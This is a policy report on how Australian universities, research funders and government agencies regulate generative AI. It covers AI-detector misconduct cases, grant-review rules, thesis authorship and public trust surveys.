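The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much students use AI. Turnitin, a US company whose software many universities use, reported that 53.6% of Australian tertiary submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI use, and 10% contained more than 80% AI-written text (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). These figures rely on Turnitin's own detection, and a submission with some AI use may be within the rules. In *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*, Turnitin executive Borek (2026) argued that heavy misuse is still limited to a minority. She may be right,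 but Turnitin sells to universities and has an interest in how they respond.

#### The Australian Catholic University case

Staff at Australian Catholic University (ACU) treated a detector's report as evidence. Internal documents seen by the ABC recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct at ACU in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The figure counts referrals of all kinds, although the ABC summarised it as about 6,000 students accused. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but did not give a different total.

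According to Broadley, ACU dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. A quarter of 6,000 would be 1,500, but ACU disputes that total and won't reveal how many students it wrongly accused of using AI. Broadley also said that about half of confirmed breaches involved unauthorised or undisclosed AI use.

The harm to innocent students could be serious. ACU took six months to clear one nursing student, and during that time her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this contributed to her not getting a graduate position. The detector attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked some students for their notes and internet search histories, which left the students to prove their innocence.

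In May 2024, ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* had already told staff they should not use the detector as the sole evidence for an allegation. By August, ACU's *Turnitin enhanced similarity report* warned that the integrity team would dismiss cases without other signs of AI use. Broadley said ACU dismissed such cases immediately, but Bergin reported that emails and documents showed the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

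The May guidance helps explain the gap, since it acknowledged that other evidence "may be difficult" to identify. Lecturers who suspected AI use often had little evidence beyond a percentage from an AI detector, so telling them to find more encouraged them to demand it from the student.

ACU abandoned the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective, but internal documents showed that it had known of problems for more than a year. It stopped asking for search histories and gave all staff and students new modules on the ethical use of AI. Broadley said investigations had improved significantly and expressed regret for how the delays had affected some students.

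Other Australian universities have used AI detectors, as ACU did. *Over a dozen unis are using AI to catch AI* (Bergin, 2025) reports that at least a dozen were using AI to detect cheating in October 2025. The University of Melbourne's official position is that a Turnitin report alone cannot prove misconduct. But a tutor told UMSU, the university's student union, that suspicion falls disproportionately on international students, who may write in the careful structures their teachers taught them.

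Misconduct investigations are hard on students, whatever prompts them. UWA's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes research drawing on a 2024 survey at two Australian universities. Such distress strengthens the case for requiring good evidence before universities investigate. Universities in the United States are also turning away from AI detectors, according to Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

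### Objections to secure assessment

If universities cannot detect AI reliably, they have to put more resources into assessments that exclude or control it. Lodge and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that securing every task would take too many resources, so they wanted universities to choose the most important points to secure. In one of their examples, a computer science program drops a first-year exam to make time for regular discussions of students' final-year code. This is a sensible trade, but it frees time only once, and a university with few exams has little to drop.

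Much of the extra work could fall on casual staff, who do a large share of tutoring and marking in Australia and are usually paid by the hour or task. An oral exam takes longer than marking a short essay and requires more confidence, because the examiner has to respond to what each student says. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and vice-president of the National Tertiary Education Union, told the ABC that staff were "struggling to keep up" with AI even without these duties. The 2025 paper recommends professional development and shared responsibility across teaching teams. This will work for casual tutors only if universities pay them for training and meetings as well as contact hours.

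One teacher at the Australian National University told The Guardian that tighter assessment was the right aim, but that universities were changing in a panic and giving staff too little support. A second, more critical teacher feared that the changes would harm disabled students and those who care for family members. For example, a student with chronic pain who writes a poor essay in two hours may write an excellent one over a fortnight. The second teacher also said their college had issued guidance encouraging in-person exams less than two weeks before semester, with almost no training.

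TEQSA's advice largely supports these critics. Lodge and colleagues warn that staff may fall back on timed exams because they are familiar, which could reduce the variety of assessment and worsen existing inequities. Secure assessment can take other forms, and staff can adjust the time, place or format for a student who needs it. A program-wide plan may help, since running eight secure assessments instead of 24 leaves staff more time for individual arrangements. None of this happens automatically, as the night-time orals at Queensland showed.

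Assessment is harder to secure for online students. Lodge and colleagues say universities should carefully reconsider degrees that depend on fully online assessment or on tasks that students complete in their own time. A live video interview is more secure than an uploaded essay, but deepfakes and hidden AI assistance weaken it. A test at a local centre is more secure still, but it may exclude the remote students, parents and shift workers for whom online degrees exist. Each university still has to decide how much inconvenience it can reasonably impose. TEQSA released a video on assuring online degrees in June 2026, and its case studies include a Curtin University briefing paper on the subject.

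Returning to exams would not guarantee security either. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reported an expert's warning that a New Zealand case involving smart glasses was "the tip of the iceberg". Will Bateman, who leads research on AI regulation at the Australian National University, argued that universities should invest in secure exam technology and need not send everyone back to handwritten papers. He thinks the expense is justified because a country whose students stop learning to think becomes dependent on foreign AI companies. The 2025 paper more modestly recommends checking whether supposedly secure assessments are being routinely compromised.

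### A mark for "personally earned" degrees

In October 2026, Proudly Human, a start-up created by a former Australian chief scientist, proposed a private trust mark for degrees to address the same problem. Times Higher Education's *New ‘trust mark’ promises to certify ‘personally earned’ degrees* (2026) reported that the company called the mark the world's first initiative to guarantee the authenticity of university qualifications.

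Such a mark could help employers if independent assessors checked how a university secures its degrees and withdrew the mark when standards fell. But it could be only as reliable as the assessments behind it, and a certifier faces the same difficulties with online students, smart glasses and unsecured electives as the university does. The mark also has no role under the Threshold Standards, which already require every registered provider to confirm that its graduates have achieved what their degrees certify. If employers come to want a separate mark for degrees that students earned themselves, they will have stopped trusting registration as evidence of this.

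## What rules apply to AI in research, grants and research training?

A researcher who uses AI at an Australian university must follow several sets of rules. A national code sets general duties, the two main funders set rules for grant applications and peer review, and each university has its own policies. TEQSA advises universities on research training, which the Threshold Standards also cover. Research involving people also needs ethics approval.

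### A code written before ChatGPT

The oldest of these rules are in NHMRC's *Australian code for the responsible conduct of research* (2018), usually called the Code. Researchers and institutions must comply with it to receive ARC or NHMRC funding. Its principles, such as honesty, rigour, transparency and accountability, apply whatever tool a researcher uses, although the Code predates ChatGPT by four years.

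| Subject | What the Code expects | What this means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Authors make a significant intellectual contribution and answer for the work | A chatbot cannot be an author, because it cannot answer for anything |
| Accuracy | Researchers report their work honestly and rigorously | The researcher is responsible for a reference that a chatbot invented |
| Data | Institutions provide secure facilities, and researchers keep proper records | Researchers need to know where a tool stores what they enter |
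| Confidentiality | Peer reviewers keep the material they review confidential | Reviewers cannot paste an unpublished proposal into a public chatbot |

The Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2024) applies the same reasoning in its position statement, warning researchers that using generative AI "will be no excuse for a breach" of its research code.

The Code is clearer about responsibility than about disclosure. Its transparency principle requires researchers to explain that a model analysed their data, but it is much less clear whether they must mention that a chatbot shortened a paragraph or suggested the research question.

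The 2018 version of the Code still applies. In a joint statement with the ARC, NHMRC (2026) announced a working group on reforming the research integrity system and a review of the guidance on handling complaints. Neither is specifically about AI. So far the funders have added separate documents on AI rather than changing the Code.

NHMRC's *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning* (December 2025) is for the committees that approve research on people. It divides uses of AI into routine and non-routine. AI features in a word processor or search engine are routine and need no extra review. For non-routine uses, such as analysing data or recruiting participants, researchers answer a questionnaire about where the data go, how they will check the output and who could be harmed. Some research offices have already adopted the guide. The Royal Melbourne Hospital's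 *If your project involves the use of artificial intelligence* asks for the completed questionnaire whenever a project's use of AI is non-routine.

The guide's categories overlap in places. It classes drafting an academic publication with AI as non-routine and using AI built into a word processor as routine, but both can produce the same paragraph. NHMRC accepts that uses will move between the categories, perhaps from month to month, and expects to revise the guide.

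### The suspect reviews of 2023

The funders' policies on AI began with a scandal over peer review. In late June 2023 ARC Tracker, a Twitter account that follows Australian Research Council grants, alleged that some assessors had used ChatGPT to write their reports on applications. One report contained the words "regenerate response", which the assessor had apparently copied from the bottom of ChatGPT's response page along with the text.

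A researcher told Research Professional News that the suspect report was no longer part of the assessment after their research office complained. Several other researchers believed AI had partly written the reports on their applications, but few assessors leave an obvious clue.

The ARC had no policy that mentioned generative AI. It told iTnews that its ordinary confidentiality principles applied to new channels as well as old ones, and it advised assessors not to use AI. This was a reasonable reading of the rules, but the advice came after assessors had submitted their reports. On 29 June, NHMRC (2023) prohibited its reviewers from entering any part of an application into an AI system, and the ARC introduced its own ban on 7 July.

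Confidentiality was the main reason for both bans. Grant applicants share ideas they have not yet published or patented, on the understanding that only the reviewers will see them. The ARC warned in its 2023 policy that anything entered into a generative AI tool "enters the public domain". This was an overstatement, since a company can store a prompt, or even train a model on it, without publishing it. But reviewers still have no right to take that risk with an applicant's ideas.

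### What the funders allow now

The April 2026 policies relaxed the bans slightly. The table compares the Australian Research Council's policy with NHMRC's *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026).

| Subject | ARC | NHMRC |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants may | Use AI, for instance to test ideas, improve language and summarise text | Use AI as a support tool in preparing applications |
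| Applicants answer for | All the content, as its authors | Accuracy and integrity |
| Reviewers may | Use AI on the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of a drafted assessment | Use AI to refine the wording of their comments |
| Reviewers may not | Use AI to help form an opinion of an application, or enter application material into public AI tools | Let AI replace their own expertise in evaluating and scoring |
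| Disclosure | Applicants and assessors must be open about AI use when the ARC asks | The announcement mentions no duty to declare AI use |

In their joint announcement, the two funders also told researchers to enter only the minimum necessary information into AI tools and to treat that information as "potentially public" (NHMRC (2026)). This advice is more accurate than the 2023 warning and easier to follow.

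The ARC now permits assessors to use AI, but only to polish an assessment they have drafted. A useful review discusses the applicant's ideas in detail, so a reviewer who pastes a draft into ChatGPT to fix the grammar may disclose those ideas. Reviewers can avoid this by removing the details first or using a tool that keeps the text private. An ARC assessor who asks a chatbot to summarise an application still breaks the rules, even if the university provides a secure one.

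It is also hard to separate polishing from writing. If an assessor asks a model to turn rough notes into a readable report, the model will probably supply reasons that the assessor never considered, and nobody can see this in the finished report. The ARC therefore relies on asking assessors directly, and it planned to add functions to its grants system by mid-2026 to support the policy. Asking directly is better than a general expectation of openness because an assessor who hides AI use has to give a false answer.

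#### What happens after a breach

The ARC can discard an assessment if it suspects the assessor used AI. This protects applicants while a funding round is under way, but they could also lose a careful review because an honest assessor's writing resembles a chatbot's. AI detectors are unreliable, so the council should look for better evidence than writing style.

A finding that someone breached the Code takes longer. The ARC refers the matter to the person's institution, which investigates, and the council itself investigates only potential fraud. Under the integrity policy that the ARC (2026) brought into force on 9 September, institutions must report the outcome within two weeks, even if they find nothing wrong. The ARC can then:

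- stop or recover grant funding;
- halt the person's current applications;
- restrict the person's eligibility for future grants;
- suspend the person from peer review.

These measures should be proportionate and will normally last no more than five years. The institution can appeal to a senior ARC officer who took no part in the decision, and the individual can appeal directly if the institution refuses.

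NHMRC's announcement sets out no penalties specific to AI. In its 2023 policy, NHMRC warned reviewers that entering an application into generative AI would breach the confidentiality deed they complete, and might also breach the Code.

Universities have a conflict of interest because they investigate researchers whose grants and publications benefit them. The main outside check is the Australian Research Integrity Committee, which the two funders set up in 2011 and which reviews how institutions handled cases (*Annual Report to the Sector, 2024-25*, 2026). The ARC also requires reports on dismissed complaints, so a university that has begun a preliminary assessment cannot drop the complaint without telling the ARC.

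### TEQSA's advice to researchers

TEQSA's first advice on research was a single page, TEQSA's *Using generative AI in research* (2023), which it published four weeks after the ARC's ban. It gives researchers ten tips:

1. Get to know the different tools and how people can misuse them.
2. Remain accountable for what you publish.
3. Understand how your institution's integrity and data security rules apply to AI.
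4. Be upfront about using AI, in line with the relevant policies.
5. Keep the tools' biases and inaccuracies in mind.
6. Find out what uploading content means for your own and others' intellectual property.
7. Never upload certain information, such as sensitive patient data, to commercial external platforms.
8. Speak up if your institution isn't explaining which uses are appropriate.
9. Know what publishers and funders require.
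10. Encourage research students to discuss AI openly and honestly.

Only the seventh tip is an outright prohibition. Several others refer researchers to rules set elsewhere, which was of limited help in 2023, when many universities had not yet written any. The eighth tip seems to reflect this.

### How can a university tell who wrote a thesis?

It is harder to verify that students did their own work in a doctorate than in a coursework degree, because doctoral candidates work for several years with little direct observation and the result depends mostly on one long document. Australian universities have traditionally sent that document to outside examiners without holding an oral examination.

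TEQSA's *Gen AI strategies for research training* (2025) gives universities checklists and examples for managing AI use in research degrees. It recommends that candidates and supervisors sign an agreement on AI use at the start of the degree and discuss the subject again at formal checkpoints. Supervisors need training too, including those who work in industry or at another university and may be used to different rules. TEQSA also wants universities to tell candidates what data they may upload, and to give outside examiners written guidance.

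The Australian Council of Graduate Research, the graduate research deans' body, had already published more detailed guidance. Its *Good Practice Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Use in Graduate Research Training* (2024) recommend that candidates acknowledge AI use in enough detail for a reader to judge how far it shaped the thesis. Candidates who used no AI should say so. The principal supervisor then confirms, to the best of their knowledge, that the declaration is accurate.

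Universities can collect several kinds of evidence that a candidate did the work:

- **Records of use.** The University of Adelaide told candidates to keep a record of the tools they used, with dates and prompts, which staff or examiners could ask to see. An honest candidate can use this to answer a suspicion, but a dishonest one can leave things out.
- **Earlier versions.** A supervisor can compare a candidate's original text with the version that AI corrected. This works best when the supervisor has read drafts throughout the degree.
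- **Explanation in person.** A supervisor who doubts that a passage is the candidate's own can ask the candidate to explain it.
- **Oral examination.** The University of Southern Queensland made an oral defence standard for doctoral students who started after January 2024.

The oral examination is the most convincing of these. A candidate who can explain why an experiment failed, or defend a choice of method against an expert, has very probably done the research. The examination is less useful for establishing who wrote the sentences, but for most doctorates that matters less. Supervisors' confirmations are weaker evidence, because a supervisor may see only the drafts a candidate chooses to show, and also benefits when the candidate finishes.

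Monash University forbids thesis examiners to use generative AI in preparing their reports, to keep the thesis confidential. The Australian Council of Graduate Research wants examiners to confirm in writing that they have not used it to assess the thesis. In its paper, TEQSA only asks universities to explain their own policies to examiners.

### From a framework to university policies

QUT and Macquarie University published an early model for turning the Code into practical rules. *A University Framework for the Responsible use of Generative AI in Research* (Smith, Tate and colleagues, 2024) describes their experience and discloses that ChatGPT randomised the order of the authors' names.

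Their framework has four layers, which a university works through in order:

1. Context: the university identifies the codes, laws, degree standards, publishers' policies and terms of service that already apply.
2. Position: it consults researchers and writes a short statement that applies the principles of research integrity to AI.
3. Implementation: it supports the statement with training, communication, software and changes to its processes.
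4. Review: it checks whether all this is working and updates it.

QUT began with a discussion paper in January 2023 and produced a formal position statement. Macquarie set up a committee and chose a "guidance note", which it could update more easily and also use to teach staff about AI. Both universities encourage responsible use, prohibit listing AI tools as authors, and support disclosing AI use in a paper's methods or acknowledgements.

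The framework's best feature is that it separates stable principles from changing products. Smith and colleagues point out that a tool that protects privacy when a project starts may stop doing so before the project ends, because companies often change their terms without telling customers. They want universities to keep checking the terms and maintain a list of acceptable services. They also warn that ethics committees may lack the technical knowledge to judge a project that uses AI.

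Part of the paper is out of date. Smith and colleagues argued that the models of 2024 could not make the judgements peer review requires, but models have since improved greatly. Their other reasons for keeping reviewers human are confidentiality and accountability, which don't depend on how capable models are. The paper also explains how two universities wrote their statements, but it doesn't test whether researchers behaved differently afterwards.

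Many universities and colleges now have similar rules or guidance. The University of Newcastle lets researchers use generative AI within limits set by the Code, funders and publishers, and one of its guidelines uses NHMRC's distinction between routine and non-routine use. University of Divinity's *SGR Guide to GenAI in Research* (2026) identifies data confidentiality as one of the most significant risks of a breach. The *HDR Guide for Ethical Use of GenAI* (2025) from the Australian Institute of Higher Education, a small private provider, requires supervisors to record agreed AI use at every milestone and confirm that a thesis is authentic before submission. The institute wrote its accompanying policy to align with TEQSA's paper, so TEQSA's advice has had some effect although it has no legal force.

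### A worked example: one candidate, three uses

Suppose a doctoral candidate has interviewed 30 nurses about violence at work. She uses a commercial chatbot to label passages of the transcripts by theme, then to draft a chapter, and later to help her supervisor prepare an ARC application for a follow-up study.

#### Coding the transcripts

This step has the strictest rules because the data are about other people's lives. Coding is data analysis, so it is probably non-routine under NHMRC's guide. The ethics committee should therefore see the questionnaire. If the committee approved the project before she thought of using AI, she should ask it to approve the change.

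The questionnaire asks whether a third party's system will keep the data or train on them. In a footnote, NHMRC warns that sending the transcripts to a company such as OpenAI may count as disclosing them overseas under the Privacy Act, which would require telling the nurses and getting their consent. A consent form that mentioned only "the research team" would probably not be enough. Removing names may not be enough either, since a colleague could recognise a nurse from the ward and the incident.

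NHMRC suggests running a model on the researcher's own hardware or using a service such as Google's NotebookLM. Running the model locally is much safer, because NotebookLM sends the data to Google's servers. The federal Privacy Act generally does not cover public universities set up under state law, so the candidate may have to follow her state's privacy rules instead.

Many researchers code interviews in specialised software that now has AI features, and it isn't clear from the guide whether those features are routine. No national rule sets an accuracy standard for AI coding. The Code requires rigour, so she should probably code a sample herself and compare the results, but she and her supervisor have to decide how much disagreement is acceptable.

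#### Drafting the chapter

University policy and the agreement between candidate and supervisor govern most of this step. UNSW, for example, refers research candidates to its existing guidelines on editing theses (UNSW (2024)). Under the graduate research council's guidelines, the candidate should acknowledge what the chatbot did, and she may need to show her supervisor her original text. If she hides the chatbot's help, she could face action both as a researcher under the Code and as a student under the university's misconduct rules.

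The gap is larger than in the first step. The guidelines explain how to acknowledge text that AI has corrected or significantly modified, but here the candidate has no original text to compare. No national rule sets how much of a thesis AI may draft. One university could accept a fully acknowledged chapter that another rejects, which is especially awkward for a candidate enrolled at both. If she wants to publish the chapter, she also has to follow the journal's rules.

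#### Preparing the grant application

The ARC's policy allows the candidate to use AI for this application. The university must certify that the participants are responsible for the application's authorship and intellectual content, and have not infringed anyone else's intellectual property. If the chatbot invents a reference, the applicants are responsible for it.

An applicant can therefore paste a proposal into ChatGPT, although an assessor may not. This makes sense when the ideas are her own to reveal, but less sense when the proposal includes an unpublished method that belongs to her supervisor or a hospital partner. The ARC's explicit ban on entering application material into public tools applies to assessors, so applicants have to rely on the certification about intellectual property, the general warning to treat inputs as potentially public, and their own agreements with partners.

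The policy also does not define when AI help starts to "compromise" an applicant's intellectual contribution. If a chatbot proposed a study's central question and a research team developed it, the ARC would regard the team as the author. The team would have to disclose the chatbot's role only if the ARC asked.

### What researchers use and what they admit

There is little Australian evidence on AI use in research. Times Higher Education reported on a 2024 survey of more than 3,400 staff at 28 universities, in which 75% of the academics said they used AI in their work. That figure is two years old and covers teaching and administration as well as research.

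Disclosure appears to be far less common than use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported a Peking University analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them, or 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on this. Of the papers in which the researchers suspected AI use, about one in 40 disclosed it. The suspected number is uncertain because it depends on detection, and some publishers don't require authors to declare simple language editing, but the gap is too wide for these factors to explain fully.

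Embarrassment is probably one reason researchers don't disclose their use of AI. *Academic (mis)uses of GenAI* (Selwyn, 2026) reports early results from an anonymous survey of academics about uses of AI they thought their colleagues might consider inappropriate. One respondent wrote, "I feel guilty. I question if I'm cheating somehow?" Because respondents chose to take part, the survey cannot show how common such feelings are. But it suggests that vague rules discourage honest researchers from disclosing even permitted uses, while doing little to stop dishonest ones.

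In February 2026 the ARC and NHMRC acknowledged that Australia lacks consistent national data on research integrity, so nobody can say how often AI leads to a breach of the Code. A national survey that opened in August, covering all disciplines and career stages, may provide better figures on AI use. According to Science & Technology Australia's *Australian researchers invited to have their say on AI in research* (2026), the survey's organisers want the results to inform government policy.

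## What does the public expect, and do the rules answer it?

The overview of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) commits the agency to making government a model of responsible AI use "in line with the Australian community's expectations". The agency's *Policy aims* page repeats the idea alongside a goal of strengthening public trust. Neither page explains what the expectations are or how to tell whether an agency has met them. The policy's appendices define AI, an AI use case and an AI incident, but not the community's expectations.

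The wording goes back to version 1.1 of the policy. The Digital Transformation Agency placed it just after describing the government's response to its public consultations on AI, so readers could at least guess where the expectations came from. The overview of version 2.0 keeps the phrase but doesn't mention the consultations.

The word "expect" is also ambiguous. People who expect an agency to explain its decisions may think that it should, or that it will. Surveys measure both, and the answers are very different.

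### Trust in AI and trust in government

Australians trust their public services much more than they trust AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They found that half of Australians used AI regularly and 65% expected it to bring a range of benefits. Only 36% were willing to trust it, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Annual Report 2025* (2025) put trust in public services at 62% and distrust at 12%.

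Neither figure measures what people think when a trusted agency uses a distrusted technology. The government asked about this in an online survey of 5,039 people, weighted to match the population, for a briefing it published in 2023. The survey asked how much people trusted government agencies "to responsibly use AI" for several purposes. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of survey results* reports that 42% trusted them to use it for faster services. For personalised advice and service, 29% trusted them, 34% distrusted them, and more than a third were neutral or unsure.

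People who knew more about AI were more trusting. Of those who said they knew AI "very well", 70% trusted agencies to use it for faster services, compared with 12% of those who knew nothing about it. This doesn't show that public education raises trust, because younger people tend to know more about AI and were also more trusting. Among those aged 18 to 24, 58% trusted agencies on faster services, compared with 27% of those aged 65 and over.

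A newer survey asked people what they think governments will do. For the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), people answered in 2025 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. The averages across OECD countries were:

- 43% for services better tailored to individual needs;
- 42% for lower costs;
- 37% for human oversight of critical decisions;
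- 35% for fair and unbiased treatment;
- 34% for openness about how and where agencies use AI;
- 32% for protecting personal information.

About a third of people were not confident of any of the six. Australia scored above the average on all of them, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*. This ministerial release gives no Australian figures for AI, but presents the results as evidence that Australians have confidence in a public service that is embracing new technology. However, the average for openness was 34%, so Australia could exceed it even if most Australians were unconvinced.

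In a 2026 survey in New South Wales, 70% of respondents were concerned about the state government's use of AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *NSW privacy survey highlights concern over AI and data breaches*. People can have this concern even if they trust an agency in general.

There is less evidence about universities. In an open consultation for the 2023 briefing, 59% of respondents trusted universities and research institutions to use AI responsibly, compared with 52% for the federal government. Only 133 people completed the survey, and they were self-selected. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked about public services, so the answers do not show whether students find the AI rules in their own courses clear or fair.

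### What people want before AI affects them

The best recent evidence on what people think organisations should do comes from the privacy regulator. In the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey (ACAPS) 2026* (2026), 1,504 adults from a randomly recruited panel chose the conditions they considered essential before an organisation uses AI to make a decision that might affect them. The survey ran from 16 to 30 March 2026, and 96% of respondents wanted at least one condition. The table matches the main conditions to the rules for federal agencies.

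| What people consider essential | Share | Nearest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to have a human review the decision | 81% | Guidance that using AI should not reduce existing review rights | A right to review where no other law gives one |
| Being told that AI is in use | 79% | Transparency statements; privacy policies from 10 December 2026 | A general duty to tell the person affected |
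| Being able to challenge the decision | 72% | Internal, tribunal and court review | A way to know that AI played a part |
| A right to request information about how AI decisions are made | 70% | A right to request reasons for administrative decisions under existing law | A specific right for automated decisions, which the government is considering |
| Checks that the AI is accurate | 70% | Full impact assessment | Published results; a full assessment of low-risk uses |
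| Tests for bias and discrimination | 68% | Full impact assessment | The same |
| A clear explanation of how the AI makes decisions | 63% | Guidance on explainability | An enforceable duty to explain |

Support for most of these conditions had risen since 2023, when 73% wanted human review. Some of the rise may reflect a change in method, because the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (2026) recruited the earlier sample through an online research panel. The question also covered all kinds of organisations. When the regulator asked separately where people expected "more responsible use of AI" with their personal information, government agencies came first with 72%. Some respondents may have meant that they hold agencies to a higher standard, and others that they think agencies will behave better than shops.

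Acceptance depends heavily on the task. Only 25% found AI acceptable for automated decisions on eligibility or risk, such as approving a loan or a benefit, while 64% accepted it for detecting fraud. In government these tasks can overlap, because an agency that uses AI to flag a possible overpayment may then demand the money back. After Robodebt, many people would want the conditions in the table to apply from the time AI is used to flag the overpayment.

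#### Notice

The rules fall furthest short on notice. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Commissioner's foreword* links the demand for notice to the new duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies. But the same survey found that 69% of people always or often accept privacy policies without reading most or all of them, according to a summary by the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland (2026).

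Review is also less useful when people aren't clearly told that AI was used. In the government's earlier survey, 63% of people had little or no understanding of when AI was being used. Someone who doesn't know that software summarised their file has no reason to ask whether it missed a page.

In its guidance for the impact assessment, the Digital Transformation Agency sensibly advises that notices should tell people how to seek a review, and that agencies should consider having a different or more senior officer carry out internal reviews of actions AI materially influenced. This comes close to what 81% of people want. However, teams see this advice only if they do the full assessment, which they can skip for low-risk uses, and members of the public cannot enforce it. Agencies could easily add a sentence to each decision letter saying what the AI did and how to ask for a review.

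#### Regulation

People also want rules with legal force. In the government's earlier survey, 66% said laws and regulations that protect the community were "very important" for trusting agencies' use of AI. Nearly a quarter of respondents to the open consultation suggested limiting AI until safeguards were in place. The AI policy is not a law, so it does not meet the demand for rules with legal force.

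Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that Australians liked a balance between safety and innovation best when they could choose between that, strict rules and minimal rules. When the middle option was removed, 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones, so that figure alone can overstate the demand for strict rules. Minderoo is campaigning for safer AI, which is another reason to check how the questions were worded.

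### A way to report concerns

By 15 December 2026, agencies must give the public a way to report AI safety concerns. This is one of the few parts of the policy that let someone outside government initiate action. The minimum requirements do not require agencies to reply to the person, publish the number of reports or explain what they changed. A safety report also differs from an appeal. A veteran who thinks a tool overlooked a medical record needs the department to reconsider the claim, and reporting the tool may not achieve that.

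Privacy complaints show why a reply matters. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner asked 173 people about their most recent privacy complaint to an organisation. Only 9% said the organisation had resolved the issue to their satisfaction, while 24% had received an explanation without a meaningful outcome and 19% had given up. The sample is small, and the complaints concerned businesses as well as agencies. The OECD's *Assessment and Recommendations* notes that many Australians appear not to know they can give feedback on public services. A form deep in an agency's website will therefore probably receive few reports, even if the agency's AI works badly.

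### First Nations peoples' collective rights

Privacy law mostly protects individuals, but AI can also harm a whole community. Suppose an agency trains a language model on recordings of elders telling stories that only certain people may hear. The agency could remove every name and still do serious harm, because the stories belong to the community.

The AI policy recognises this in two ways. Two of the five scope criteria refer to the collective rights of cultural groups "including First Nations peoples", so a use that threatens those rights, or materially influences administrative decisions that affect them, needs an impact assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency also includes Indigenous cultural and intellectual property in its definition of an AI incident. That part of the definition covers harm from breaches of "obligations under applicable laws", so it applies only where a law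 already protects the knowledge.

These provisions require officials to consider collective rights but do not let communities decide. Under the policy, an agency could identify a risk to a community's rights, record it, and proceed without the community's agreement. Participants in the government's workshops wanted more, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* reports that Indigenous people may need to decide how agencies use data about them. This is the principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, under which communities control, manage and benefit from their own data.

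Some agencies may go further. The National Indigenous Australians Agency plans to assess its AI uses for "cultural safety risks" as well as privacy and security, according to ANU Cybernetics' copy of its statement. An assessment by the agency's own staff would still fall far short of community control.

### Who is consulted before an agency decides?

Many community representatives told the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet that government could manage the risks of AI only with design input from the people who use its services. They were particularly concerned about groups that depend on those services. However, one workshop exercise described a system that arrived late because the community had fully co-designed it.

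The policy does not impose a general duty to consult the public. The Digital Transformation Agency's guidance is for teams to map the people an AI use may affect, and it suggests a workshop or brainstorm with "a diverse team". A team can do this without speaking to anyone who may be affected. Consulting experts is also "not mandatory", though agencies should consider it for complex or novel systems. Later sections of the assessment recommend wider consultation but do not require it.

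The plan for AI in the public service has similar limits. In the plan's chapter on trust, the Digital Transformation Agency promises "open and transparent engagement with communities", but the consultation arrangements it names, such as enterprise agreements and agency consultative committees, are for public servants.

#### What Veterans' Affairs changed

Without a duty to consult, consultation depends on each agency's promises, which it can withdraw. In late 2025 the Department of Veterans' Affairs told veterans that it would engage with them "when new proposals on AI are considered", through channels ranging from social media to national forums of ex-service organisations. It also said its AI Advisory Board, which includes a veterans' representative, would "ensure there is proper consultation".

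ANU Cybernetics recorded on 26 February 2026 that the Department of Veterans' Affairs had removed the promise about new proposals. The department's current statement makes only a general commitment to "transparent engagement" with veterans on how it plans to use AI and how it uses it now. The list of channels is almost the same, and the board still exists, but its role is now to "support" consultation.

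The old promise specified when the department would engage with veterans, but the new wording does not. Under the old promise, veterans could point to a broken commitment if the department considered a new AI tool and said nothing. The timing is also unfortunate, because the February revision disclosed the use of AI to analyse what veterans write in their claims. By October the department had also disclosed a Microsoft tool that extracts information from emails to help sort claims. Under the old wording, a veterans' group could have asked how the department had engaged with veterans on that proposal.

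None of this shows that the Department of Veterans' Affairs stopped consulting. It still asks participants in its document reader pilot for consent, and it explained the trial to veterans in *Artificial intelligence at DVA*, though that is different from asking them whether to hold it. The department also now uses AI features in its consultation platform to summarise feedback and find common themes, and staff review the output. This may help it read more submissions, but a summary of common themes can miss an unusual objection from one veteran.

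### Does openness build trust?

The policy relies on the idea that transparency, accountability and oversight will strengthen public trust. Global Government Forum's *Digital transformation drives increase in public service trust in Australia* provides some support for this. It quotes Gordon de Brouwer, the head of the Australian Public Service Commission, as saying that people whose trust in public services had grown often mentioned better transparency and communication. But they also mentioned shorter waits, better digital services and more helpful staff, and they were not talking about AI in particular.

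The OECD found that optimism about government AI was by far most strongly associated with confidence that government would regulate new technologies appropriately. That fits what Australians say they want, but it is a correlation. Someone who thinks well of the government will probably answer both questions favourably, so the result doesn't prove that better regulation would make anyone more optimistic.

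People also have to know about a safeguard, such as an agency's transparency statement, before it can reassure them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet concluded that frameworks will build trust only if government explains them clearly, and found little awareness of those that already existed. In Minderoo's February 2026 research, only 9% of Australians had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute.

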